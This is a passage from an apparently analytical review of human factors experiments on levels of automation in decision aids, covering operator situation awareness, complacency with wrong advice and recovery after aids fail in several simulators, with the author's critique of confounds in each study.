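| 90% accurate | 0 of 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 90% accurate | 4 of 10 | 90% | 84.6% |
| Always accurate | 4 of 10 | 90% | 94% |

In the last row the recommendation is more reliable than the diagnosis on which it rests. More generally, let d be the accuracy of the diagnosis, a the accuracy of the choice, and s the share of wrong diagnoses that share a remedy with the true fault. The recommendation is then right with probability

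a × (d + (1 − d) × s).

If d is 90 percent and s is 40 percent, this exceeds the accuracy of the diagnosis when a is above about 96 percent. So adding a stage of automation doesn't have to lower reliability, although it will in many tasks.

Shared remedies can also produce the reported effect when people depend equally on diagnoses and recommendations. In the last row, people who believe everything the aid tells them would do the wrong thing on six of the ten occasions when the diagnosis is wrong, and on all six occasions when the recommendation is wrong. An experimenter who scores actions would find error rates of 60 percent for wrong diagnoses and 100 percent for wrong recommendations, and might conclude that recommendations make people more dependent, even though both groups obeyed the aid completely. Raising the number of wrong recommendations to match the number of wrong diagnoses would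 not change either percentage.

How far this applies depends on the task. It can hardly explain the icing result, because wing and tailplane stalls need nearly opposite responses, and a pilot who is wrong about the location will usually do the wrong thing. The air defence and targeting experiments are more open to the problem. In air defence, an aid may mistake one type of hostile aircraft for another, but the person using it would engage either type. In the targeting task, a wrong distance in a list of pairings may not change which pairing is best, while a wrong recommendation is wrong about the pairing itself, which is what the experimenter scores.

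Operators who know an aid's overall reliability know how often it fails, but not whether it is failing now. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that people who know only the overall figure find it hard to decide, case by case, whether to follow the advice. They studied a display that continually updates the system's confidence in its own output, and Bragg and colleagues included a similar display in their design for the icing interface. Such a display is another feature to hold constant when comparing aids, because a low-confidence warning beside a diagnosis but not beside a recommendation would make errors easier to catch in the diagnosis group, even if the error rates were matched.

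### What crossing reliability with the type of aid can settle

Rovira and colleagues tested each type of aid at both 80 and 60 percent reliability. At 80 percent, the decision aids were wrong no more often than the information aid, but their errors reduced accuracy more. The simplest version of the reliability confound, that some aids failed more often than others, therefore cannot explain the difference.

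The answer also depends on reliability. The information aid had a clear advantage only when the aids were fairly reliable, and at 60 percent reliability its errors hurt people's performance too. A simple account of trust would predict the opposite, because people should rely less on an aid that is wrong two times in five, and its errors should then hurt them less. Perhaps the frequent errors made people doubt the correct entries in the list as well, or left them with so much checking to do that their own decisions suffered. Eighteen participants are too few to choose between these explanations with any confidence. But even in this one task, information aids were not always safe when wrong.

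An engineer deciding whether to extend an information aid into a decision aid should compare the two at the reliability each would have in use. Suppose the information is right 80 percent of the time and, when it is right, the added choice is right 75 percent of the time. If wrong information never leads to a right choice, the recommendation will be right 60 percent of the time. Comparing the information aid at 80 percent with the decision aid at 60 percent includes the fall in reliability as a consequence of automating more, whereas a comparison at equal reliability excludes it.

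Neither comparison makes the errors equivalent. Two aids set to 80 percent reliability are wrong equally often, but a wrong entry in a list may not be as serious, or as easy to spot, as a wrong choice of target. Matching reliability also doesn't restore the options missing from the screen.

This matters for the choice of display. In their abstract, Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In a later summary, Bragg and colleagues allow that a command display may be better when a pilot has to react at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They favour a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. A stall can fit both cases, because the pilot has no time and a wrong action can be very serious. With nearly nine stalls in ten after incorrect information, the reliability of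 the aid would matter more to the choice than the speed of the response.

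## Keeping the operator involved: the experiments of Endsley, Kiris and Kaber

The experiments on wrong advice suggest that a fallible aid should stop at the diagnosis. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley and her co-authors recommend, more broadly, automating a job only as far as the operator still takes an active part in it. They blame many accidents on operators who were "out of the loop", only watching while the machine controlled the process. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot itself failed and the aircraft fell thousands of feet.

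If this is right, the lumberjack effect comes from people becoming less involved, and a medium degree of automation (DOA) may avoid most of it. Testing this requires many conditions between manual work and full automation, but the more conditions there are, the harder it is to make them differ only in DOA.

### A navigation task with five degrees of help

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated the decisions in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Gawron (2019) describes their five conditions in *Automation in Aviation*. In the first, people decided and acted alone. In the second, the system made suggestions. In the third, it decided and acted if the person agreed, and in the fourth, it did so unless the person vetoed the decision. In the fifth, the person did nothing.

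When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions, and the slower decisions went with lower situation awareness (SA). The loss of SA depended on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can follow along without comparing the alternatives, which they would have to do if they worked out the route themselves.

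Gawron reproduces a graph of correct responses from this experiment, probably to the questions about SA, with manual control at the top and full automation at the bottom. The meta-analysis gives the experiment a tau of −.84 both for SA and for performance after the automation was withdrawn. With five conditions, tau can have that value only if three of them tied and the less automated condition did better in every other pair. Most likely, manual control did best, full automation did worst, and the three conditions in between did not differ significantly.

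Without the manual condition, the value would still be −.71 or lower, whichever three conditions tied. The result is therefore more robust than the SA value for the capsule study, which came from comparing manual work with having any aid. The automated conditions in this experiment seem to differ from one another. But if the obvious reading is correct, the difference is between full automation and all the other conditions, and the experiment provides little evidence on whether approving a decision is worse than choosing from suggestions.

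The five conditions are also not equal steps along one scale. Moving from suggestions to approval gives the system two jobs at once, deciding and acting. Moving from approval to veto doesn't change who decides, but if the person does nothing, the system now acts instead of waiting.

The conditions also differed in how much practice they gave. People in the manual condition made navigation decisions throughout, while people under full automation made none until the system failed. The full-automation group's first decisions might therefore be slow because they were out of practice, even if they knew the situation well. Endsley and Kiris list loss of skill separately from loss of SA as a possible cause of trouble after automation fails. Low SA went with slow decisions, which favours their explanation, but people with less control also had less practice, so lack of practice could produce the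 same pattern.

### Ten levels of one game

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided control into four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. The person monitors alone at level 1, the computer monitors alone at level 10, and the two share monitoring at the levels in between.

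| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
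| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Three neighbouring pairs of levels (3 and 4, 6 and 7, 7 and 8) cannot be ranked without deciding which function counts for more, although the numbering suggests a ranking. Level 3 leaves implementation entirely to the computer, while level 4 returns part of it to the operator but adds computer help with generating options. Level 7 automates more of the generation than levels 6 and 8 but less of the selection. The meta-analysis reported that none of its studies involved such a trade-off, but these levels do, unless they were regrouped for the analysis.

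Kaber and Endsley describe what is evidently the same experiment in more detail. Thirty university students played a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and incurred penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. There were always more boxes than they could eliminate, so they had to plan.

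The students did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed at three random moments for one minute, and the student had to play manually. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. If each student did only these four trials, the experiment had 60 trials with failures, or six per level, which is very little data for comparing ten levels.

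Even so, the withdrawal of automation is the least confounded part of the design. It happened equally often at every level, so reliability cannot explain the differences in recovery. The frequent returns to manual play also kept everyone in some practice, which makes loss of skill a less likely explanation than it was in the navigation task. But because the failures were frequent, they were hardly surprising, unlike the rare breakdown that worries most designers.

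### More automation, but not more of the same

The students eliminated the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped only with implementation. They did considerably better there than with manual control, and better than at the levels where the computer also helped to generate or select options. Whether the person or the computer selected the option made no significant difference.

Endsley and Kaber found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer shared the task of generating options than when either did it alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating options may have overloaded the students, but students at levels 2 and 3 generated all the options themselves and did best. A more plausible burden is having to read the computer's suggestions and compare them with one's own plan.

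Suppose a student takes two seconds to pick a box and four seconds to eliminate it by hand, a rate of ten boxes a minute. If the computer cuts the elimination time to two seconds, the rate rises to fifteen. If the computer also displays a list of suggested targets that takes two seconds to read, the rate falls back to ten. Both changes raise the degree of automation, but the first removes physical work and the second adds mental work.

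The ranking also depends on the measure of success. Students let the most boxes reach the deadline under manual control and the fewest at levels 7 and 8, so the best levels for avoiding misses were not the best for eliminating boxes. The meta-analysis gives this experiment a tau of .64 for routine performance, which fits the missed boxes better than the eliminated ones. Assuming no other differences between levels, tau for eliminated boxes would be about −.16 if all the automated levels beat manual control and about −.45 if only levels 2 and 3 did. The same experiment can therefore count for or against the claim that more automation helps routine work.

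When the automation was withdrawn, students working at levels 3 and 8 took the longest to regain control and then dealt with the fewest boxes. At these two levels, students queued boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think the students were concentrating on future targets and overlooked what was happening at the time, including the failure.

Endsley and Kaber conclude more broadly that taking people out of implementation harms recovery. But the computer does all the implementation at seven of the ten levels, and the more detailed account applies only to the two with queues. If the lumberjack effect held, recovery would be worst at levels 9 and 10, where the person has least to do. Instead, one of the two worst levels was near the bottom of the scale, and the pooled value for return-to-manual performance is .03.

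The queue is a confound by the test used for side tasks and veto deadlines. The experimenters could have automated implementation without asking anyone to plan ahead, because a computer can do all of it while accepting one target at a time. A designer can also remove this confound, perhaps with a signal that interrupts the planning when the automation fails.

### Who found the higher levels more work?

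In the meta-analysis, the experiment is one of only two in which more automation greatly increased workload, with a tau of .80. This may be because people who generate options alongside the computer have to evaluate its ideas as well as their own. However, Endsley and Kaber report that workload was lower when the computer selected the option, which it mostly does at the higher levels of automation.

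If workload was lower at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selects or helps to select, and did not otherwise differ, tau would be −.67. If SA was higher at those four levels and did not otherwise differ, tau would be +.67, close to the .60 that the meta-analysis lists for SA. The listed SA value thus agrees with what Endsley and Kaber report, but the listed workload value has the opposite sign from the one their report implies.

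The meta-analysis may have used a different comparison from the full article, but a sign error seems more likely. Recalculating from the published taus with the sign reversed changes the mean tau for workload across all 12 studies from −.24 to −.38, t from −1.28 to about −2.25, and the one-tailed p from about .11 to about .02. The evidence that more automation makes work feel easier may therefore be stronger than the pooled result suggests, and the supposed increase in workload at higher levels is not an established finding that needs explaining.

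### When watching improves awareness

The SA results are a problem for the theory of passive processing. Students understood the situation best at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they no longer had to select targets alone. These levels include full automation, which had the worst result in the navigation task. The advantage appeared only in answers to questions about what the situation meant, such as which targets mattered most. Answers about what was on the screen, or what would happen next, did not differ significantly.

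Kaber and Endsley attribute the result to workload. Students who had to select targets as well as monitor the screen and plan had less time to look at the boxes. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that taking work away from people can either raise or lower their SA. Perhaps it lowers SA when people had time to think and no longer have a reason to, and raises it when they had been too busy to look. The navigation task may have been closer to the first case and the box game to the second.

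Better SA did not ensure better recovery either. Students at level 8 were among the worst at coping when the automation stopped, even though they had been among the best at understanding the task while it worked. The experimenters measured SA and recovery in separate trials, so they could not tell what a student knew at the moment of a failure. Still, loss of SA, at least as these questions measured it, is a poor explanation for the bad recovery at that level.

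Later experiments by the same researchers do not settle which pattern is typical. Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), in *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, studied remotely operated robots and found something much closer to the lumberjack effect. The pooled values for the first three experiments show how far they disagree:

| Task | Routine performance | After withdrawal | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
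| Navigation, 1995 | not included | −.84 | −.84 |
| Moving boxes, 1999 | .64 | .03 | .60 |
| Remote robots, 2000 | .32 | −.41 | −.63 |

The robot study also has a value of −.78 for workload, so its operators felt less burdened as automation increased, while their SA declined. The lumberjack account predicts this combination, which did not occur in the box game.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, added another variable, adaptive automation, which passes control back and forth between person and machine over time to manage the person's workload. Two operators can therefore use equally automated systems while one spends much more time in manual control and gets more practice and a more current picture of the task. An experiment that varies only the level of automation leaves out this difference. The pooled values for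 the 2004 experiment are .60 for routine performance, −.60 for workload and .26 for SA, so here too SA did not fall as automation rose.

### Is passivity a confound or the mechanism?

In the navigation task, passivity seems to mediate the effect of the DOA. An experimenter can't give every decision to the machine and still have the person make them. If people under full automation lose track of the situation because they have stopped comparing routes, that loss is an effect of full automation.

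But calling passivity a mediator assumes that it does some harm, and the navigation experiment did not test this separately. Endsley and Kiris varied who made the decision and inferred how people's thinking had changed. A direct test would keep the automation the same and change only how actively people think, for example by asking half of them to choose a route before they see the system's choice. If passivity is what harms SA, this half should keep more SA than the other half, even though the system still makes every decision that takes effect.

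Automation changes other things along with the operator's passivity. In slides from 2000, SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists changes in workload and in the interface among the ways automation affects SA. A poorer display is a confound if the experimenter could have avoided it, but workload is harder to classify. Some reduction in workload is unavoidable when a machine does the work, but the extra reading in the box game depended on how the computer presented its suggestions.

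"Engagement" also covers several different things. At level 3 of the box game, students were thoroughly engaged in planning, which seems to be why they missed the failure. Students under full automation had no control but understood the priorities well. Measuring engagement by the number of decisions a student made would give a different ranking from measuring it by attention to the current state of the screen. That attention is what matters when automation stops, and keeping people busy does not guarantee it.

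How operators use the attention that automation frees also matters. Students in the box game had little else to look at, but drivers may turn to something unrelated to the road.

### Partial and full automation of a weapons release

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared two conditions that differed much less than most of the levels in the box game. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they had to follow a path, correct abnormal lights and gauges, and find and destroy ground targets by choosing the right weapon for each shape. Only the targeting was ever automated. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

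Each pilot flew three four-minute manual trials and, between them, one six-minute trial with partial automation and one with full automation. Half the pilots could use partial automation first and half full automation, which protects the comparison from simple practice effects. In every condition, targets appeared about once a minute and the lights or gauges needed correcting about twice a minute.

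Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation, but Hancock also reports that they followed the flight path more accurately under full automation. Neither version was therefore better overall, although the response times, taken alone, would support keeping the pilot involved. Both differences were barely significant (t = 2.28 for response time and 2.25 for path-following; the threshold with 12 pilots is about 2.20). Response times under manual control did not differ significantly from those under either form of automation.

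The reported path-following errors also conflict with Hancock's interpretation. The average error is given as 1.19 for manual flight and 1.37 for the automated conditions, which would mean that automation made pilots less accurate, but Hancock treats the difference as an improvement throughout. The two numbers may have been swapped. Until someone checks them against the data, the apparent advantage of full automation for flying is uncertain.

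The response times do not fit the idea that full automation makes people passive. Hancock suggests that supervising the weapon took more attention than releasing it. On this account, pilots under partial automation could look away from the targeting area because nothing would fire without their consent. Under full automation they had to keep watching in case the computer fired at the wrong moment, which would explain why they were slower to notice the lights at the edge of the display.

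The instructions probably added to this difference. To stop pilots from ignoring the fully automated task, Hancock told them that he would ask afterwards how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, and reminded them just before that trial. They had to watch and keep count under full automation, whereas under partial automation they only had to check and release each weapon. The counting is a confound because he could have required it in both conditions. He added it to hold engagement steady, which shows how an experimenter who tries to control a mediator can introduce a new difference between the conditions.

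The pilots reported no significant difference in workload, although Hancock had expected full automation to feel more demanding because it left them responsible but without direct control. The trials may have been too short or too easy to reveal a difference. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, but the pilots noticed almost every error. Because they missed so few, the experiment cannot show whether releasing the weapon themselves made them better at catching the computer's mistakes.

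## Returning to manual control in life-support and submarine simulators

Hancock's pilots flew with each form of automation for only six minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill or learn to depend on a computer. People in the space-capsule experiments used their aids for much longer. Two of these experiments used versions of the same task, but their results seem to conflict on what happens when the aid stops. People recovered better after using the most automated aid in the 2002 experiment, but did slightly worse after using it in the 2012 experiment.

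### Why the most automated aid did better in 2002

Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, compared three kinds of help for dealing with faults in the capsule's atmosphere. The least automated was a computerised guide to finding the fault. The medium version diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The most automated version diagnosed the fault and carried out the repair, subject to the operator's approval or veto. The help failed completely in 10 percent of the trials, and operators had to cope without it.

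While the automation worked, operators diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, and their workload was lower. When it failed, they took longer to identify faults. To the team's surprise, this slowdown was larger with the medium version than with the most automated one. From the readings operators chose to look at, the team concluded that those who no longer had to carry out repairs used the time to study the fault. On this view, taking work away can improve understanding, provided the interface makes the readings easy to access.

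The veto makes it hard to know whether the automation produced the benefit. According to Manzey and colleagues, the most automated aid always waited a fixed time before sending the repair order, so nobody could speed up the repair by agreeing early. Suppose the wait is 30 seconds and a proper check of the diagnosis takes 20. A person with this aid can check without delaying the repair, while a person with the recommending aid can save 20 seconds by skipping the check. The group with the most automated aid will therefore probably check more, regardless of whether the person or the aid carries out the repair.

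A deadline can also have the opposite effect. If the check takes 40 seconds, the repair will start before the person has finished, so it may be sensible to hurry or give up. Unequal time pressure is therefore an awkward confound, because the fixed interval might have helped or hurt the people who had it, depending on whether it was long enough for the checks they wanted to make.

People were still improving with practice during the experiment, so a comparison between normal trials and failure trials depends partly on when the failures occurred. The veto interval may also have changed how much people learned. Someone who spends every interval reading gauges is practising diagnosis and will be faster at it when the aid fails. In that case the better recovery is real, but an aid that only recommended actions might have produced it too if it enforced a pause.

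The reported advantage was also limited to finding the fault. Both the medium and the high version did the diagnosis, so neither group had to find faults alone while its aid worked. The versions differed in who carried out the repair, but the result doesn't show that people who had handed over the repairs could still do them well. Perhaps for this reason, Manzey and colleagues describe the 2002 experiment in two ways. They cite it early in their article as evidence for higher automation, and later in support of medium levels where manual skills have to be maintained. The abstract by Lorenz and colleagues fits the first description.

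### A cleaner comparison in 2012

Manzey and colleagues removed the deadline by making the aid that executed actions wait for the operator to confirm them. The three aided groups and the manual group each had 14 students.

In a first session of four and a half hours, the students learned the system and practised dealing with every type of fault by hand. They all passed a test on the procedures before the experimenters randomly assigned them to groups on the second day. Those who were to have an aid then practised with it. The aid made no mistakes during this practice, but the experimenters told them it would not be perfect and warned them to check its diagnoses.

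Each 40-minute block had six faults, matched across blocks for type and complexity, and every group faced the same ones. The fourth block had the extra fault that the aids misdiagnosed. Throughout, every student had the same side tasks, which were to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

The groups performed similarly in the first block, where 81 to 87 percent of their diagnoses were correct. Over the three blocks with an aid, the aided groups' accuracy rose to about 100 percent, while the manual group averaged 91 percent. The table compares the three aids.

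| | Diagnosing aid | Recommending aid | Executing aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Mean time oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 (42.9%) | 7 (50%) | 5 (35.7%) |

The recommendation added almost nothing to the diagnosis. Perhaps the students had learned the procedures so well that a list of steps told them little they didn't know. The gain came when the aid also carried out the repair, and part of that gain is trivial. Only the executing aid helped to keep the oxygen in range during a repair, so the shorter time out of range largely measures how well the machine does this. (The difference from the recommending aid also fell short of significance, at p < .07.)

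Workload fell in every group during the middle blocks and fell most with the executing aid. Students with that aid got better at recording the carbon dioxide level as soon as they began using it, while the other aided groups improved more slowly. Workload rose again in the last block, when all the aids were gone, and rose most for the students who had used the executing aid.

### Faster work or less checking?

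The difference in the time to identify a fault is more surprising, because all three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment. Manzey and colleagues infer that people with the executing aid accepted the diagnosis sooner. They also found that this group spent less time verifying diagnoses than the group with the diagnosing aid.

These two findings rest on nearly the same measurement. The experimenters defined identification time as the time from the alarm to the correct repair order, and verification time as the time from the alarm to the first repair order, right or wrong. Almost every first order in these blocks was correct, so the two times were nearly always the same. The same seven or eight seconds therefore count as both a benefit of automation and a sign of neglect. Whether they are good or bad depends on whether the aid is right, which it was 18 times out of 19.

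Some of those seconds may also have been unrelated to checking. People with the diagnosing aid had to choose the repair order from a menu, while those with the executing aid only had to confirm. If using the menu took four seconds, it would account for about half of the difference. An experimenter could measure this difference in task demands by timing people who already know the answer.

A better measure of checking is how many of the necessary readings each person called up before sending the order. The students called up about 93.5 percent of them, and this share did not differ significantly between aids or decline over the three blocks. They did stop looking at readings that were useful but not essential, which seems sensible.

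The aids' effects differed only for the faults that were hardest to check. Checking a simple fault took two readings, and checking one of medium complexity took three or four. The hardest faults took two readings and two actions, because two possible diagnoses looked the same until the operator intervened. Students with the executing aid usually looked at the readings but tended to leave out the actions. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who never had to operate the controls after a diagnosis also stopped operating them to check one. If so, the loss of hands-on work also reduced checking, which makes it hard to treat practice and engagement as separate.

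Less checking did not lead to more commission errors, however. The executing group made the fewest, although with 14 people per aid the comparison is very imprecise. The approximate 95 percent interval for the difference between the executing and recommending aids runs from about 50 percentage points fewer errors with the executing aid to about 22 points more. (This is a recalculation from the published percentages.)

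These errors suggest that the number of readings people call up doesn't fully measure how well they check a diagnosis. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual, even when they had called up every reading they needed. They may have looked at the readings without thinking about them.

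A second experiment in the same article tested this with 88 new students, all using the executing aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked the students what they had just seen. Eleven had followed the aid. Six of them had skipped part of the check and five had completed it, but four of those five could not correctly report what the readings had shown. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest inattention rather than a deliberate choice to trust the aid.

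This second experiment also varied the students' experience before the critical error. Half of them had already seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only 4.5 percent of that half followed the later one, compared with about 20 percent of the others. Seeing 20 correct diagnoses instead of five made no significant difference. Seeing a single failure changed the error rate more than any change of aid did in the first experiment.

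The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies widely between experiments with the same DOA. In the first experiment, five of 14 people followed the executing aid's wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of 44 in the second who had likewise never seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues mention rates of 21 and 75 percent in two earlier studies from their laboratory, both of which used an aid that diagnosed the fault and suggested what to do. Someone comparing a diagnosing aid in one study with an executing aid in another could easily mistake this variation for an effect of DOA.

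### The cost of lost practice

In the last block the students worked by hand again. Manzey and colleagues compared each aided group's performance with its performance in the first block, before it had any help. There were no significant effects on the share of correct diagnoses, and all three groups identified faults faster than at the start, probably because of practice. Two hours with an aid that named every fault apparently did not stop the students from learning to find faults themselves.

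The only sign of harm was that the executing group controlled the oxygen level slightly less well. The published test compares this group with the pooled diagnosing and recommending groups (F(1,38) = 4.46, p < .05).

Pooling the two groups is reasonable because both had stabilised the oxygen themselves throughout. But the evidence is thin. The p value is about .04, and the experimenters tested three measures of recovery, for which a standard correction would require a p value below about .017. Because of technical faults, the oxygen data are also missing for four students, three of them in the recommending group. That leaves 38 people with an aid rather than the 40 implied by the published F, but correcting this hardly changes the p value.

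If using the executing aid does harm later manual control, lost practice is the most obvious explanation. During the 18 repairs in the three middle blocks, students without the executing aid got at least 18 minutes of practice at holding a subsystem steady by hand, while the executing group got almost none. By the start of the last block, the executing group had done this in only six repairs since training, compared with about 24 for the other two groups.

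A loss of situation awareness (SA) fits this result less well, because people who had lost track of the system should also have had trouble finding faults, and they did not. The last block tested what people could still do, but it hardly tested whether they knew what was going on when the aid stopped. The aid stopped after a break between blocks, and an alarm announced every fault, so nobody had to take over a half-finished repair or notice a fault unaided.

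Lost practice can be separated from automation by the test used for side tasks and veto deadlines, because the experimenters could have given the executing group some repairs to stabilise by hand between blocks without changing what the aid did while it was in use. In a real control room, operators get that practice only if someone arranges it, so for a buyer choosing between aids, the lost practice is part of the total effect. The distinction still matters for the remedy. If operators only lack practice, regular drills should help and the plant can keep the more automated aid, but drills will not restore awareness that operators lose because the aid does too much.

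Manzey and colleagues see a parallel with the navigation task of Endsley and Kiris, where they report that the greatest loss occurred in the group whose expert system acted with the person's consent, much like the executing aid. This casts doubt on the simplest interpretation of the pooled value for that task, that only full automation differed from the other conditions. The value fits equally well if the three most automated conditions were equally bad and all worse than suggestions alone.

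The 2012 design removes many of the differences that confound other comparisons. It holds constant the faults, the error rate, the side tasks and the access to raw readings, and it has no veto deadline. The main remaining difference is practice at manual control, and after the automation was withdrawn, the only harm was to the skill that one group had stopped practising. This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the 2002 experiment. Lorenz and colleagues found an advantage in identifying faults, while Manzey and colleagues found a disadvantage in controlling the system, and both can be true.

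### Tracking ships from a submarine

A group at the University of Western Australia compared the same kinds of aid in a simulated submarine control room, where participants tracked the position and behaviour of surrounding vessels, known as contacts. They had to classify each contact, mark the point at which it would come closest to the submarine, and order a dive when necessary. Unlike faults in the capsule, contacts triggered no alarm, so participants had to keep watching the display.

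Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (published online in 2019), compared manual work with two aids. The low-degree aid helped participants gather and analyze information, and the high-degree aid recommended decisions. Late in the task, the automation either disappeared unexpectedly or gave incorrect advice.

The aid with a low degree of automation (DOA) improved performance moderately but reduced situation awareness (SA), and people did worse on the work it did not support. The high-DOA aid improved performance more and lowered workload, and its drawbacks were no greater than those of the low-DOA aid. With either aid, people coped well when they knew it had been switched off. They also coped well when the high-DOA aid gave wrong advice. Moving from analysis to recommendation therefore helped without adding harm, which contradicts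 the idea that the harm begins at that step.

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (published online in 2021), by Tatasciore, Bowden, Visser and Loft, compared aids one step higher in degree of automation, one that recommended actions and one that carried them out. The failure again came late in the task and was a wrong classification, which the first aid recommended and the second carried out.

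Both aids lowered workload. The recommending aid improved the work it supported but made people worse at their other duties, perhaps because they spent time reading and judging the recommendations. The executing aid did not impair other duties, and SA and return-to-manual performance were no worse than with manual work. But its users were less likely to notice the wrong classification than users of the recommending aid, and immediately after the failure they classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked manually throughout.

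Routine performance with the executing aid was perfect in this experiment because the machine did the work and was always right until the failure. Such a score measures the software, so people's contribution can be seen only in their other duties and when something goes wrong.

### Where the two simulators agree

| Effect | Capsule, 2012 | Submarine, 2019 | Submarine, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aids compared | Diagnosing, recommending, executing | Analysing, recommending | Recommending, executing |
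| Routine performance | Best with the executing aid; the other two about equal | Better with the recommending aid | Perfect by default with the executing aid |
| Workload | Lowest with the executing aid | Lower with the recommending aid | Lower than manual work with both |
| Situation awareness | Not measured in the comparison of aids | Worse than manual work with the analysing aid; no extra cost from recommendations | No cost from the executing aid |
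| Wrong advice | No significant difference between aids | People coped with wrong recommendations | Users of the executing aid noticed it less often |
| After withdrawal or failure | Slightly worse control with the executing aid | People returned to manual work | No lasting cost from the executing aid |

The simulator results are most consistent for routine work. Automating more of the task improves performance and makes the work feel easier, although which increase in automation helps varies. Recommendations did little for students in the capsule simulator, who had spent hours learning the right responses, but did more for people tracking ships.

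Neither simulator provides much evidence that people lose the ability to make decisions. The capsule students could still diagnose faults, and the submarine participants could still work manually once they knew they had to. The only decline after withdrawal was in continuous hand control, which the submarine task required much less. Hand control may need steady practice, while a well-learned rule for classifying things lasts an hour or two without use. A laboratory session is too short to test what happens after a year of disuse, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their weak effects may understate the problem in real work.

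The effects of wrong advice differed between the capsule and submarine simulators, and one likely reason is that only the capsule's executing aid needed the operator's consent. It acted only after the operator confirmed, so the operator had to make a decision about every wrong diagnosis. The submarine's executing aid acted without confirmation. Its users had to notice an error among actions that required nothing from them, while users of the recommending aid had to accept or reject the wrong recommendation. The capsule experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference.

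Consent could also help to explain the 2002 result. An aid that waits for a possible veto before acting gives people time to check its choice, one that waits for a click gives them a reason to approve quickly, and one that acts without consent gives them no prompt or set time to check. Researchers describe all three as automating the execution of the action. If consent matters this much, "executing aid" is too broad a label, and results from one form of consent may not apply to another. No experiment described here varied consent while keeping the rest of the aid the same, so this is a conjecture based on comparing experiments with different tasks and participants.

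### Missed conflicts in air traffic control

Members of the submarine group have since studied the question with far more people, in an air traffic control simulation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) assigned 102 students to each of two aids. Participants guided aircraft through a sector and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other. They trained by hand and then worked through three half-hour scenarios with their aid.

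The higher-DOA aid resolved conflicts by itself, moving one of the two aircraft up 1,000 feet. The lower-DOA aid highlighted every pair flying at the same altitude on converging paths and left people to work out which pairs would conflict. Both aids handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six, when they kept running but gave no advice.

People whose aid had the lower degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The experiment had more than 200 participants, so this result is much better supported than the drop in performance on return to manual control in the capsule. The experiment also rules out the simplest confound, because both aids failed equally often and on equally hard conflicts.

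But the two groups had very different amounts of practice. People using the lower-DOA aid had to intervene in all 30 conflicts, while those using the higher-DOA aid had to intervene in six, spread over an hour and a half. The aids also differed in how they treated some of the aircraft pairs that participants were expected to judge. The scenarios included 18 near-misses, in which two aircraft at the same altitude came close without breaking the separation rules. The lower-DOA aid highlighted both near-misses and conflicts, so its users practised telling them apart throughout.

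The highlighting may also have made the aid's failures easier to spot. The lower-DOA aid was supposed to highlight every converging pair at the same altitude, so any such pair without a highlight was one it had missed, and in these scenarios all the missed pairs were conflicts. An attentive user could therefore recognise a failure without calculating how close the aircraft would come. With the higher-DOA aid, the user had to work out whether a pair left alone was a missed conflict or a near-miss that needed no action, and there were three times as many near-misses as missed conflicts.

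So participants with the higher-DOA aid may have spent some of the extra time on a calculation that the other group could avoid. It is unclear whether many participants noticed this shortcut, and they still had to find the unmarked pair among the other traffic. An experimenter could remove the difference by having the higher-DOA aid highlight the same pairs while also resolving the conflicts, which would add information to the display without reducing the automation.

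Such differences in display can change performance by themselves. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose how much information to see was no better than a fixed setting.

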